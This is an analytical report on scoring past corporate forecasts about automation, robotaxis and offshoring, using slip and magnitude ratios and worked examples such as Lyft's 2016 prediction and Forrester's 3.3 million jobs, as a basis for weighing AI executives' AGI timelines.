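# How well executives' automation and outsourcing forecasts have held up, and how to weigh AI leaders' timelines

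## Why past corporate forecasts matter for AI timelines

Company leaders have long predicted when a machine will do a certain job, or how many posts will have disappeared or moved abroad by a given year. In recent years the most closely watched of these forecasts have come from the heads of AI companies. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a German newspaper in 2025 that he would be very surprised if 2030 came without models able to do things people cannot, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. The same article gives 2027 as the year named by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Elon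 Musk expects AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to a Russian news report by Jin (2026), *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*.

A student choosing a degree or a ministry planning its training budget has to decide how far to believe an AI leader's timeline, usually without being able to inspect the technology behind it. They have one reason to trust it and one to doubt it.

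Executives see unreleased products, budgets and internal plans that outsiders do not. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman said OpenAI had built models more advanced than GPT-5, its flagship at the time, but lacked the infrastructure to release them. An outsider who extrapolates only from public products may therefore be relying on outdated information.

Executives also gain from being believed. When Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, Futurism observed that the message suited the company's need for more money and computing power. Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that OpenAI also plans to list its shares, though not before 2027. In the same interview he said he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop development. That promise about safety does not remove the financial interest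 in an exciting forecast. Still, people can profit from saying something true, so the interest alone does not make the forecast date wrong.

Neither consideration settles the matter by itself, so it would help to know how past forecasts turned out when the speakers also had inside knowledge and a stake in the answer. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) polled experts on research priorities in their field, and the experts put this kind of check, the validation of existing forecasts, among the most important topics.

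### The inside view and the outside view

The case for consulting the past rests on a distinction from psychology between the *inside view* and the *outside view*. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. Forecasters who take the inside view estimate a date by imagining how the plan at hand will unfold, step by step. Those who take the outside view set most of that detail aside and start from how similar past cases, called the *reference class*, turned out.

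*Beware the 'inside view'* recounts how Kahneman learned, from a project of his own, the difference between judging a project from the inside and judging it by the record of similar ones. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft of the textbook. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took another eight years, four times the team's central estimate, and the education ministry never used it.

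Fox's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. He knew the relevant history but did not connect it with his forecast until somebody asked, which suggests that an executive with long experience of an industry can make the same error. If Fox had left out the 40 percent of teams that never finished, the project would have looked much safer than it was. A record of corporate forecasts would mislead in the same way if it included only the events that eventually happened.

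Kahneman uses the reference class to make a baseline prediction, the best guess about a case when one knows only its category. The forecaster then adjusts it for what is particular to the case. For example, one would guess that a woman in New York City is of average height for women there, but would guess higher after learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. Kahneman also concedes that the close match between Fox's range and the outcome was a fluke. A well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. *From Nobel Prize to project management* recounts that in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged the use of reference classes alongside traditional forecasts.

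The best-known result of the inside view is the *planning fallacy*, Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 term for the confident belief that one's own project will go to plan, even though one knows that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, describe academics who carry home a full briefcase every Friday, intending to finish everything in it, although they have never got past the first job or two on previous weekends.

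The three psychologists also measured the effect by asking 37 students who were close to finishing their honours theses for a best estimate of when they would submit. The average estimate was 33.9 days, but the students took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Even when the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half of them met that date.

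Yet students who predicted a longer wait did tend to take longer. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. A forecast can therefore be badly biased and still carry information. If executives resemble these students, it makes more sense to correct an early date than to dismiss it. But they may not, because a student largely controls a thesis, and no student was raising capital based on a submission date.

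Buehler and colleagues also found that when observers predicted how long someone else would take, they made more use of that person's past performance and erred in the opposite direction, overestimating the time needed. Sceptics who have heard many failed predictions about technology are in the observer's position and can overcorrect.

Another objection is that the outside view may not suit AI forecasts at all. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on forecasting methods, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who accepts that the outside view is the better approach to problems whose causes closely resemble those of earlier ones. He argues that it fails on new kinds of problems because people just end up disputing which past cases are similar. This objection seems serious when the forecast is that AI will outdo every human expert, since nothing in business history is much like that.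 It is far weaker when the forecast is that firms will install new software in their call centres and employ fewer people there, because firms have tried roughly that before and their predictions are on record.

### Four kinds of claim

The forecast "Software will do the bookkeeping by 2031" could mean several things. Suppose a company is developing Tallyman, a program that closes a firm's accounts at the end of each month, and in 2030 the company's chief executive makes four forecasts about it.

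| Kind of claim | What the speaker forecasts | The forecast about Tallyman | When it comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | That a technology will be able to do something by a date | It will close a mid-sized firm's books as accurately as a trained bookkeeper by 2031 | 2031 |
| Launch claim | That a product or service will be in real use by a date | Paying customers will be running it by 2032 | 2034 |
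| Adoption claim | How widely people or firms will use a technology by a date | Half of all mid-sized firms will use it by 2034 | 2041 |
| Workforce claim | How many jobs employers will cut, move or change by a date | Employers will have a third fewer bookkeepers by 2035 | Not by 2045 |

The program passes its test on schedule, but the launch slips by two years because auditors refuse to sign accounts that no person has looked at. Many firms have years left on contracts for their old accounting software and see no reason to hurry. Once bookkeeping is cheap, small businesses that never kept proper accounts begin to order them, and some bookkeepers move into checking Tallyman's output. Employment therefore falls much more slowly than use of the program rises. An investor who cared only about the technology would call the chief executive an excellent forecaster, but someone who had abandoned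 a bookkeeping course in 2030 might disagree. The four events could also happen in a different order, since an employer who believes the forecast may stop hiring bookkeepers before Tallyman works.

AI leaders mostly give dates for what AI will be able to do, while many listeners want to know about jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman gave 2030 for models that can do what people cannot. In the same interview, Altman said he could easily imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the economy's present tasks "in the not very distant future", which is a claim about adoption with no date. Researchers' estimates can be misread in the same way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a well-known estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 percent of jobs were susceptible to automation in the coming decades. Frey and Osborne were estimating how many jobs could be automated, not how many would disappear.

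Altman has since described the gap between capability and adoption. In an August 2026 interview, which 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises in Chinese, he said that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected a rapid shake-up of the software industry, and that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He cited himself as an example, since he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and maintains to-do lists as he has for twenty years, even though he has OpenAI's Codex agent available. An admission of error from someone with a product to sell deserves some credit, but this one attributes the delay to customers and does not reflect badly on the product.

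Capability claims pose a particular difficulty because the speaker may never specify what would count as success. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and then told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Even the predicted year can change when a forecast is repeated. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Amodei predicted AI would beat people at almost everything "by 2027", but the wording in the January 2025 report that the article links to is "shortly after 2027".

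Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that such vagueness may partly explain why most earlier forecasts of AI progress did poorly. Their counterexample comes from a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. "Human-level intelligence" has no comparable number that everyone can check.

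### Three kinds of speaker

It also matters whether executives are forecasting what their own company will do. The head of a bank who forecasts how many back-office jobs it will cut knows the plans and has the authority to carry them out. Such a forecast is partly a statement of intent, and the bank can make it come true by cutting the jobs whether or not the new software works.

A vendor's sales forecast is about what customers will buy or what the product will do for them. Vendors know their technology better than anyone, but they know their customers' offices less well and can't make anyone buy.

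Consultancies and research firms often base projections on executives' plans. They ask managers at many companies what they intend to do, add up the answers, and scale the total to an industry or a country. These projections can look more independent than they are. If the managers all base their answers on their companies' plans, pooling the answers will average out individual quirks but not shared optimism. Some consultancies also sell advice on the change they are projecting.

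The head of an AI company usually speaks as both executive and vendor. Altman, for example, decides what OpenAI builds and also sells it. Such executives know when their next model is due and control the date, but these advantages help them little in forecasting employment across the economy, which depends largely on other employers' decisions.

### Four earlier waves

Offshoring, call-centre automation, robotic process automation and self-driving trucks each prompted many forecasts, with dates or figures, of how soon people would lose work to them. Most of those dates have now passed.

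Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether to a supplier or to the company's own staff there. Cheap telecommunications made it practical for office work such as programming and claims handling. Forecasts of how many jobs would leave the United States and other rich countries peaked in the years after 2002. Research firms and consultancies, including Forrester Research and Deloitte, made many of the most widely repeated forecasts, some after asking executives about their plans.

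Call-centre automation began with interactive voice response (IVR), a telephone system that uses keypad menus or speech recognition to let callers do things like check a balance without talking to a person. Expectations were high around 2000, when speech recognition became good enough to sell, and again with the chatbots of the late 2010s and those built on large language models after 2022. Vendors and research firms such as Gartner made most of the forecasts, and in the latest round the chief executives of companies with large customer-service operations made them too.

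Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that does rule-based office tasks by operating other programs as a clerk would, for instance by copying figures from an emailed invoice into an accounting system. Forecasts about RPA peaked between about 2015 and 2020. They came from vendors such as UiPath and Blue Prism, consultancies that helped clients install the software, and the heads of large banks talking about their own back offices.

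Forecasts about self-driving trucks peaked between about 2016 and 2021 and came chiefly from the developers, including Otto, TuSimple, Embark and Aurora. Embark and Aurora went public in 2021 through SPAC mergers, in which a company merges with a listed shell and usually shows investors its forecasts. Of the forecasters in the four waves, the founders of these companies were in the position most like that of today's AI executives, because they had inside knowledge of an unfinished technology and were raising money based on its prospects.

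## Choosing the forecasts and scoring them

The four waves produced far more predictions than anyone could score, and many are too vague to score. The first step is to choose which to include, using rules that don't depend on how they turned out. A forecast qualifies if a named person or organisation made it, it gives a date and a quantity or event that others can check, and a source from the time records its wording.

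These rules exclude much of what executives say, including three of the following four remarks from the American ride-hailing company Lyft. According to Edwards (2025), in *There is ‘zero likelihood’ self-driving cars will replace human drivers*, Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, sees no chance of robots replacing drivers "in any reasonable time frame". That remark is excluded because it has no date. Risher also said he would be surprised if self-driving vehicles brought in 10 percent of Lyft's business by 2030, which qualifies. NBC Chicago's *Lyft Plans to Build a Hybrid Network of Autonomous and Driver Vehicles* reports that John Zimmer, then Lyft's president, told CNBC that autonomous cars would do "five percent of the trips", but he gave no year. Tessier (2026), in *Lyft accélère le déploiement des robotaxis Waymo*, reports that in November 2026 Lyft's finance chief forecast significant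 growth by the end of the year in its Nashville fleet of robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. That forecast can't be checked because it doesn't specify how many cars would count as significant.

Using sources from the time guards against errors introduced by memory and retelling, but even same-week coverage can distort a forecast. When Zimmer predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would soon provide most of Lyft's rides, ITPro's *Lyft founder* claimed in its headline that they would own the roads in 2021, a much bigger claim. The scorer should use the speaker's own words whenever they are available.

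The second step is to sort the forecasts into capability, launch, adoption and workforce claims, splitting any statement that contains more than one.

The third is to write down what would count as the event happening, before checking whether it did. The definition has to specify the threshold, the place, the source of the figures and what "by" means. If someone says in October 2026 that a product will arrive "by 2027", the lead time could be three months or fifteen. Giving every speaker until the last day of the named year is generous, but it treats them all alike.

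Scorers usually know how an old forecast turned out, and it is hard to write a neutral definition of success for one that is famous for failing. Someone who hasn't studied the outcome could write the definition from the original wording alone. The scorer could also use two reasonable definitions and publish both results.

### The two ratios

The fourth step is arithmetic. The *slip ratio* measures lateness:

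slip ratio = (time from the forecast to the event) ÷ (time from the forecast to the date it named)

A ratio of 1 means the event came on time, 2 means it took twice as long as forecast, and anything below 1 means it came early. Kahneman's textbook team has a ratio of 4.

The *magnitude ratio* measures size:

magnitude ratio = (amount that came about by the forecast date) ÷ (amount forecast)

The four forecasts about Tallyman, the imaginary bookkeeping program, show why the sorting has to come first. The capability claim came true on time, so its slip ratio is 1. The launch took four years instead of two, a ratio of 2, and adoption took eleven years instead of four, a ratio of 2.75. The workforce claim was forecast to take five years and had still not come true after fifteen, so its ratio is at least 3. One person made all four forecasts about the same product, but the ratios differ so much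 that an average would not describe any of them.

Both ratios can usually be calculated for adoption and workforce claims. If a forecast said that half of mid-sized firms would be using Tallyman in 2034, and a fifth were, the magnitude ratio would be 0.4. For a workforce claim, the magnitude ratio compares the actual change in jobs with the forecast change, so a forecast that the number of bookkeepers would fall by a third scores 0.3 if it falls by a tenth. If the number rose instead, the ratio would be negative.

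The slip ratio doesn't show how long a delay lasted. A product promised in one month and delivered in two scores 2, the same as one promised in five years and delivered in ten, so it helps to record the delay in years as well. The median, the middle value when the scores are in order, is a safer summary than the average, which can make forecasts look too early even when the errors balance out. For example, if one event takes half the forecast time and another takes double, the errors are proportionally equal and opposite, but the ratios of 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, which looks like lateness.

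### Forecasts that are still open

The fifth step covers forecasts whose date has passed without the event. Their final slip is unknown, but it is at least the time elapsed so far divided by the lead time. Tallyman's workforce claim, for example, has a recorded slip of "at least 3".

Leaving out unresolved forecasts can make the median slip look too small. Suppose five forecasts have slip ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, at least 2.0 and at least 3.0, with the last two unresolved. The median is 1.5, however late those two turn out to be. Leaving them out lowers it to 1.2, because they are the two worst forecasts.

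A minimum value can, however, be far below the final score. A forecast that fell due last month may enter as "at least 1.0" and eventually score 5. If many of the minimums are below the median, the median itself is only a minimum. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They handle it with survival analysis, which also works for late forecasts.

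Forecasts that are not yet due, such as Risher's for 2030, should not be scored until their due dates, even if they come true early. Counting early successes while leaving the rest pending would make the record look better than it is.

### Lyft's self-driving rides, scored

On 18 September 2016 Zimmer published an essay on the future of city transport. Its main prediction was that "a fully autonomous fleet of cars" would provide most Lyft rides across the country within five years. Krisher (2016), in *Exec*, reported the prediction the same day, and IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars* quotes its wording. The forecast has a named speaker, a date, a share of rides that can be checked and a source from the time it was made.

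Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) lists the essay's other claims that self-driving cars would run on fixed routes as early as 2017 and on changeable routes, at under 25 miles an hour, from 2018. Those are launch claims, whereas the predictions that self-driving cars would handle most Lyft rides within five years and all of them within ten are adoption claims.

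The most natural reading of the main forecast is that cars with no human driver would provide more than half of Lyft's American rides within five years of the essay, by 18 September 2021. By that year Lyft had sold its self-driving unit to Toyota, according to an article in The Conversation on why driverless cars are late. Lyft had been running self-driving test rides in Las Vegas with a partner, but these were a negligible part of its business, so the magnitude ratio is roughly 0. The forecast had still not come true by early December 2026, 10.2 years after the essay, so the slip ratio is at least 2.0.

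Lyft's results don't give the share of its rides now taken in robotaxis, but other figures put an upper limit on it. Lyft (2026) counted 262 million rides in the second quarter of 2026. According to Lyft's web page for Nashville riders, Waymo provides 500,000 trips a week in the United States, or about 6.5 million a quarter. If all those trips had gone through Lyft, they would have made up 2.5 percent of its rides. The 262 million includes bicycle hire and European taxis, and if only half were American car rides, the limit would be 5 percent.

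The true share must be far lower, since Waymo gets most of its passengers without Lyft. Tamburin and Muller (2026) report in *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville* that Lyft began matching riders with Waymos in September 2026, only in the neighbourhoods nearest Nashville's centre, and that a new depot will serve hundreds of the cars. If 500 cars each carried 25 Lyft passengers a day, they would supply about 1.1 million rides a quarter, or 0.4 percent of Lyft's total.

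A different definition can turn this failure into a success.

| What counts as "happened" | When it happened | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft offers test rides in self-driving cars | 2018 or earlier | Below 0.5 |
| Lyft matches riders with Waymos that have nobody at the wheel | September 2026 | 2.0 |
| Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | Not by December 2026 | At least 2.0 |

The first row relies on a later Engadget article, which reported that the Las Vegas tests go back to at least 2018. Zimmer predicted a majority, which this row's definition leaves out, though a defender could truthfully say that self-driving cars reached Lyft well within five years. The second row also leaves out the majority. Its score is almost the same as the third row's, but it is final, while the third will keep rising and will reach 3 if robotaxis still carry a minority of Lyft's riders in September 2031.

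A harsh scorer could instead take "fully autonomous" to mean level 5 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering body. The Conversation describes a level 4 car as driving itself most of the time and a level 5 car as driving itself all of the time. By that definition, a Waymo that works only in certain neighbourhoods doesn't count, and adding cars to the Nashville fleet would never make the forecast true. Few people who read the essay in 2016 would have cared about that distinction, as long as the car arrived without a driver.

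Zimmer's prediction about every ride came due in September 2026, the month the Nashville service began. It was the bolder of the two, but its slip ratio is only "at least 1.0" because its lead time was twice as long. A minimum slip is not very informative when a forecast has only just expired.

Lokmat Times' *Autonomous cars won't soon take the role of human drivers on Lyft* (2022) reports that in October 2022 Zimmer could not imagine Lyft needing fewer drivers at any time in the next "decade-plus". This claim is about the workforce and his 2016 forecast was about adoption, so they conflict less than they seem to. If cheap robotaxis attracted enough new passengers, Lyft could use a great many of them and still need all its drivers. The slip ratio doesn't fit the new claim, because it predicts that something will not happen. The claim can't be confirmed before late 2032, though it could be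 proved wrong at any time.

A revised forecast gets its own entry, and the original keeps its score. If we kept only the latest forecast, Lyft's record would omit Zimmer's missed 2016 forecast, and a company that kept postponing, as the truck developer Aurora did with its launch date, would never be counted as late.

### Hits, misses and half credit

Many published records mark each forecast right or wrong instead of using the ratios, so the success rate depends on how near misses are counted. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its team grades publicly a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the team counted 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. The success rate is 48 percent if only full hits count, 57 percent if partial successes get half credit, and 67 percent if they get full credit.

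The choice of scoring rule matters more in a small batch. The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partials and three misses, so they score 20 percent on the strict rule and 45 percent with half credit for partials. The strict rule makes 2025 the worst year in the record, while half credit makes 2018 the worst.

A forecast may be graded partial because the predicted event happened on a different scale, because a different company brought it about, or because the outcome fell just short of a threshold. The team does its own grading and advises readers to be suspicious of these verdicts. The magnitude ratio removes some of the discretion, because an outcome of 80 against a forecast of 100 is recorded as 0.8 and nobody has to decide whether that is close enough.

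Marking forecasts only as right or wrong also hides how late an event was. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The slip ratio is about 4, which is poor for a one-year forecast but quite different from predicting something that never happens.

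Success rates are also hard to compare between forecasters because they depend on how daring the forecasts were. The State of AI Report team points out that someone who predicted every year that nothing unusual would happen would score well without telling readers anything useful.

### How the scoring goes wrong

The State of AI Report's list is valuable because it is complete. A writer who wanted to show that AI predictions fail could take 23 genuine examples from it and leave out the other 46. Most press collections of failed predictions are made roughly this way. The article in The Conversation was written to explain why driverless cars had disappointed, and Zimmer's forecast appears there because it failed, which makes it a good worked example but a bad sample. That is a reasonable way to write about driverless cars, but anyone who built a record from such articles would find a failure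 rate near 100 percent, whatever the true rate was.

To reduce this bias, the scorer can pick a topic and a period first, then go through news reports, company filings and conference talks from that period and keep every forecast that meets the inclusion rules. Some bias remains because reporters prefer bold forecasts. Several outlets covered Zimmer's essay within days, while a transport executive who expected little to change by 2021 would have struggled to get into any of them. Filings and regular surveys help because companies and researchers issue them whether or not the contents are exciting.

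Vague wording lets scorers find the result they expect. Fortune (2016) reports that, in the same 2016 essay, Zimmer wrote that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025. A sceptic might require 99 percent of households to give up their cars, while someone sympathetic to Lyft might accept 80 percent. The choice doesn't affect the score here, because no big American city came near either figure. It matters when the outcome falls between the two readings, as it does for several claims by AI leaders. The scorer should then use the reading that most listeners would have taken at the time, or report both scores if two readings were equally natural.

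Conditional statements are easy to mistake for promises. Suppose Tallyman's chief executive had said in 2030 that customers would be using the program by 2032 if auditors agreed to sign its accounts. If the auditors refused, the forecast was never tested, and it is fairest to list it as void. If they agreed and customers still stayed away, the forecast failed. Executives could abuse this rule by attaching a condition to every forecast, so a condition should count only if it was in the original statement and outside the company's control. "If our engineers finish on time" would not count. Publishing the number of void forecasts beside each speaker's score also helps.

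The last common error is to count one opinion many times. The news reports of Zimmer's essay all record a single forecast. An undated set of Lyft slides repeats the five-year prediction in almost the same words, though if a Lyft employee showed them a year later, the deadline had moved to 2022. The slides also forecast a billion autonomous rides a year by 2025. Lyft expects to pass a billion in 2026, but only by counting rides of every kind. The billion-ride forecast, the two predictions about Lyft's rides and the one about car ownership all failed, but all depended on driverless cars being ready by about 2021, so they are much closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A scorer can keep every entry in the list but give the group the weight of a single forecast when calculating the median.

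## Offshoring forecasts, 2002 to 2016

The best-known offshoring forecasts gave a number of jobs and a year, so they qualify for the record. They are harder to score than Lyft's robotaxi forecast because nobody in the United States counted the jobs that moved abroad.

### Forrester's 3.3 million jobs

In November 2002 John McCarthy, an analyst at Forrester Research, projected that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015. Datamation's *Nearly 1 Million IT Jobs Moving Offshore* reports that the jobs paid $136 billion in wages and that McCarthy expected them to go to countries like India, Russia, China and the Philippines. By 2004 Time was calling the number "something of a mantra for the jobless recovery", the slow return of jobs after the 2001 recession.

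GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described Forrester's method in September 2004. The analysts ranked each occupation in 18 categories of service work on four factors related to offshoring. They used their judgement to convert each rank into the percentage of jobs they expected to move offshore by 2005, 2010 and 2015, then applied those percentages to reliable official job counts for 2000.

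McCarthy also expected a wave of departures over the next 16 months, then a two-year slowdown while executives assessed the results, and then an acceleration until 2015. Humberto Andrade of Technology Business Research told Datamation that there would be no slowdown, because many companies had been experimenting with offshoring for years and were ready to go further.

Within eighteen months Forrester had moved towards Andrade's view. In May 2004 it estimated that 315,000 jobs had moved offshore by the end of 2003, and it raised its forecast for the end of 2005 by about 40 percent, from 588,000 to 830,000. This time its analysts had drawn on surveys of companies and business leaders, four trips to India and briefings from vendors. Yet they raised the 2015 total only from 3.3 to 3.4 million, and attributed even that change to updated official job counts.

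*Offshoring (a.k.a. Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Insecurity Among U.S. Workers* (Levine, 2004), a report for the Congressional Research Service, gives Forrester's revised forecast year by year. Forrester expected 290,000 jobs to move offshore in 2005 but only 100,000 in 2008, so the revision still included a slowdown, but a later one. It expected the total to reach 1.7 million in 2010 and double by 2015, so checking the forecast in 2010 would have revealed little about the accuracy of the second half.

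The forecast may also have affected offshoring itself. In its 2004 announcement, Forrester listed publicity about savings and pressure from senior managers to have an offshore strategy among the reasons for the faster pace. The widely quoted forecast that 3.3 million jobs would go abroad probably added to that pressure.

### What the critics said

Some critics doubted that much offshoring was happening. Foreign Policy's *Dissecting the outsourcing hypothesis* (2004) argued that no statistics showed a massive loss of good jobs. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the press had treated a count of departing jobs as a net loss, and that Forrester had done no economic modelling of the jobs that would replace them. GAO made a similar point about the replacement jobs and noted that several forecasters, including Forrester, sold consulting services to companies.

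Others accepted the number but argued that it was small. Levine calculated that 3.4 million jobs would be about 2 percent of American employment in 2015. Brookings' *Offshoring Service Jobs Bane or Boon and What to Do* converted the forecast into roughly 250,000 layoffs a year, compared with about 15 million Americans who lost their jobs involuntarily annually.

CFO's *Pick a Number, Any Number…* reports that Cynthia Kroll, an economist at Berkeley, considered Forrester's projection conservative and put the number of jobs at risk as high as 14 million. However, Kroll was estimating how many jobs could move, not how many would.

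Most of these objections concern what the number meant and don't show that it was wrong. Total American employment could have grown between 2002 and 2015 even if 3.3 million jobs had gone abroad.

### Why nobody knows how many jobs moved

Offshoring is hard to measure partly because it is hard to decide what to count. Levine points out that a company might hire a foreign supplier, send work to its own subsidiary abroad, or buy from an American contractor that has some of the work done overseas. Growing companies are even harder to classify. If a bank needs 500 more programmers and hires them all in Bangalore without dismissing anyone, whether it has offshored 500 jobs depends on whether it would otherwise have hired programmers at home, which the bank may not know.

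American labour statistics record how many people work in an industry or occupation, but usually not why that number changed. One exception is a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of mass layoffs, in which employers gave their reasons. GAO reports that in 2003 employers attributed 13,000 of 1.5 million layoffs to relocation overseas. About 96 percent of those 13,000 were in manufacturing, which would leave about 500 in services. Forrester estimated that a cumulative total of 315,000 service jobs would have moved overseas by the end of that year.

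The gap exists partly because the survey tracked only large job cuts. It counted layoffs at workplaces with more than 50 employees, and only when at least 50 people claimed unemployment insurance within five weeks. If an insurer moved its claims department to India over three years and didn't replace the American staff who left, the survey would count none of those jobs. BLS officials also told GAO that some employers who gave "reorganization within the company" as their reason may have been offshoring. BLS began asking about relocation more directly in 2004, but kept the size thresholds. The survey therefore gives a minimum that is far too low to test Forrester's forecast.

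Private estimates from the time are closer to Forrester's. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2004 that American companies had sent 400,000 service jobs overseas since 2000, according to CFO. Global Insight, an economic consultancy, attributed the loss of 104,000 information technology jobs between 2000 and 2003 to offshoring, in a study cited by GAO. Forrester's figure for computer jobs by the end of 2003 was 102,000. This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because analysts at different firms often talked to the same industry, and a technology industry association paid for the Global Insight study.

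Researchers who used official data generally thought offshoring was modest. Bednarzik (2005), in *Restructuring information technology*, concluded from employment trends that offshoring in the sector occurred "but not to a great extent". The National Academy of Public Administration's *Off-Shoring* (2006) drew on confidential company records and described services offshoring from 1998 to 2004 as "quite small" among the multinationals and industries it studied. Those companies were much more likely to outsource work to other American firms than to send it abroad. Neither conclusion contradicts Forrester, which estimated that less than 1 percent of jobs in the affected categories had moved by 2003.

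The evidence did not improve much after that. In December 2012, three years before the deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *Offshoring (or Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Loss Among U.S. Workers* still found no database showing how many workers had lost their jobs to offshoring.

### Why employment figures can't settle it

Forrester forecast how many jobs would move abroad. The number of programmers or accounts clerks the country has now is a poor test of that forecast, because it reflects the net change in jobs.

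Cato gives a hypothetical example in which American companies create 1.3 million new computer jobs by 2012 and put 300,000 of them abroad. Domestic employment rises by a million, so anyone looking only at that figure would conclude that no offshoring had happened. It is just as easy to mistake other job losses for offshoring, since an occupation can shrink because of software or a recession without any jobs going abroad.

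The choice of starting date can affect the measured change in employment as much as offshoring does. Cato's figures show employment in computer systems design rising from 679,300 in April 1996 to 1,339,200 in April 2001, at the end of the dot-com boom, and falling to 1,098,900 by April 2004. Just as the offshoring forecasts appeared, the industry had lost about 240,000 jobs since 2001 but gained about 420,000 since 1996.

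A better method is to compare occupations that could easily move abroad with those that could not. BLS economists identified 160 service occupations that they judged possible to offshore, which employed about 30 million people in 2007. According to the Congressional Research Service, employment in these occupations grew slightly faster between 2001 and 2007 than in service work as a whole. However, the 33 most vulnerable occupations had below-average growth in both jobs and wages. Offshoring could explain that, but so could automation, because the group included many bookkeepers and clerks whose routine work could be done by software or sent to a supplier in India.

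### Blinder's count of jobs that could move

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder estimated that between 22 and 29 percent of American jobs could be done from abroad, either already or within a decade or two. This was the estimate that alarmed people most, though it was not a forecast of job losses. The year before, Blinder had made a cruder guess of 30 to 40 percent, based on the industries people worked in. For the 2007 estimate, he went through 817 occupations individually.

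Blinder ranked occupations by how easily the work could move offshore, based on whether it had to be done at a particular place in the United States and whether it required face-to-face contact with the people it served. Keyboard data entry scored 100, the maximum, and medical transcription 95, while lawyers and farmers scored 25 or below. The scores are only a ranking, so 95 does not mean a 95 percent chance of moving offshore.

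According to the Congressional Research Service, Blinder classed 59 occupations, with 8.2 million workers, as highly offshorable, and another 151, with 20.7 million, as offshorable. These two groups made up his 22 percent estimate. His 29 percent estimate also included 74 occupations, with 8.8 million workers, that would be hard to offshore.

Blinder acknowledged that his ranking was subjective. He had wanted an objective one, but mechanical methods gave strange results. One existing index, based on how geographically concentrated each occupation was, rated lawyers and judges as 96 percent tradable and data entry clerks as 7 percent.

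Blinder writes in his abstract, "I make no estimate of how many jobs will actually be offshored." He expected far fewer jobs to move than could, and pointed out that millions of factory jobs were still in the United States after decades in which companies could have moved them. His percentage measures exposure, like Frey and Osborne's figure for automation, which makes it a capability claim in this report's terms, about what communications technology would allow. He also expected service offshoring to become a major phenomenon in the coming decades, but he attached no number to that prediction, so it can't be scored.

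### Ozimek's check

Twelve years later, the economist Ozimek (2019) tested whether the occupations Blinder had rated as more offshorable had lost jobs. In *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, he matched Blinder's scores to Census Bureau employment data for 414 occupations. He found no relationship between an occupation's 2007 score and how fast its employment grew over the following decade. The result held when he weighted occupations by size and when he left out those that Blinder had considered impossible to offshore.

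Ozimek then looked at how many people in each occupation worked from home. The national share had risen from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and the increase was greatest in occupations Blinder had ranked as most offshorable. Ozimek thought Blinder was right that technology would let people do more work remotely, but wrong to focus on the possibility that those people would be abroad. Many employers who could have hired someone in India instead hired someone in another part of the United States.

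Ozimek's report also uses data from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace that benefits when companies hire remotely. But the report's main test does not depend on that data, and the test is strong evidence against the fear that tens of millions of exposed workers would soon lose their jobs.

It is much weaker evidence against Forrester. In 2004 Forrester equated 830,000 jobs with 1.6 percent of the affected categories, which implies that those categories held about 52 million jobs. It expected another 2.3 million jobs, about 4 percent of that total, to leave between 2007 and 2015. Blinder cites BLS projections for 2004 to 2014 in which some large occupations grow by more than 50 percent and others shrink by as much as 36 percent. An average loss of 4 percent would be hard to detect among changes of that size.

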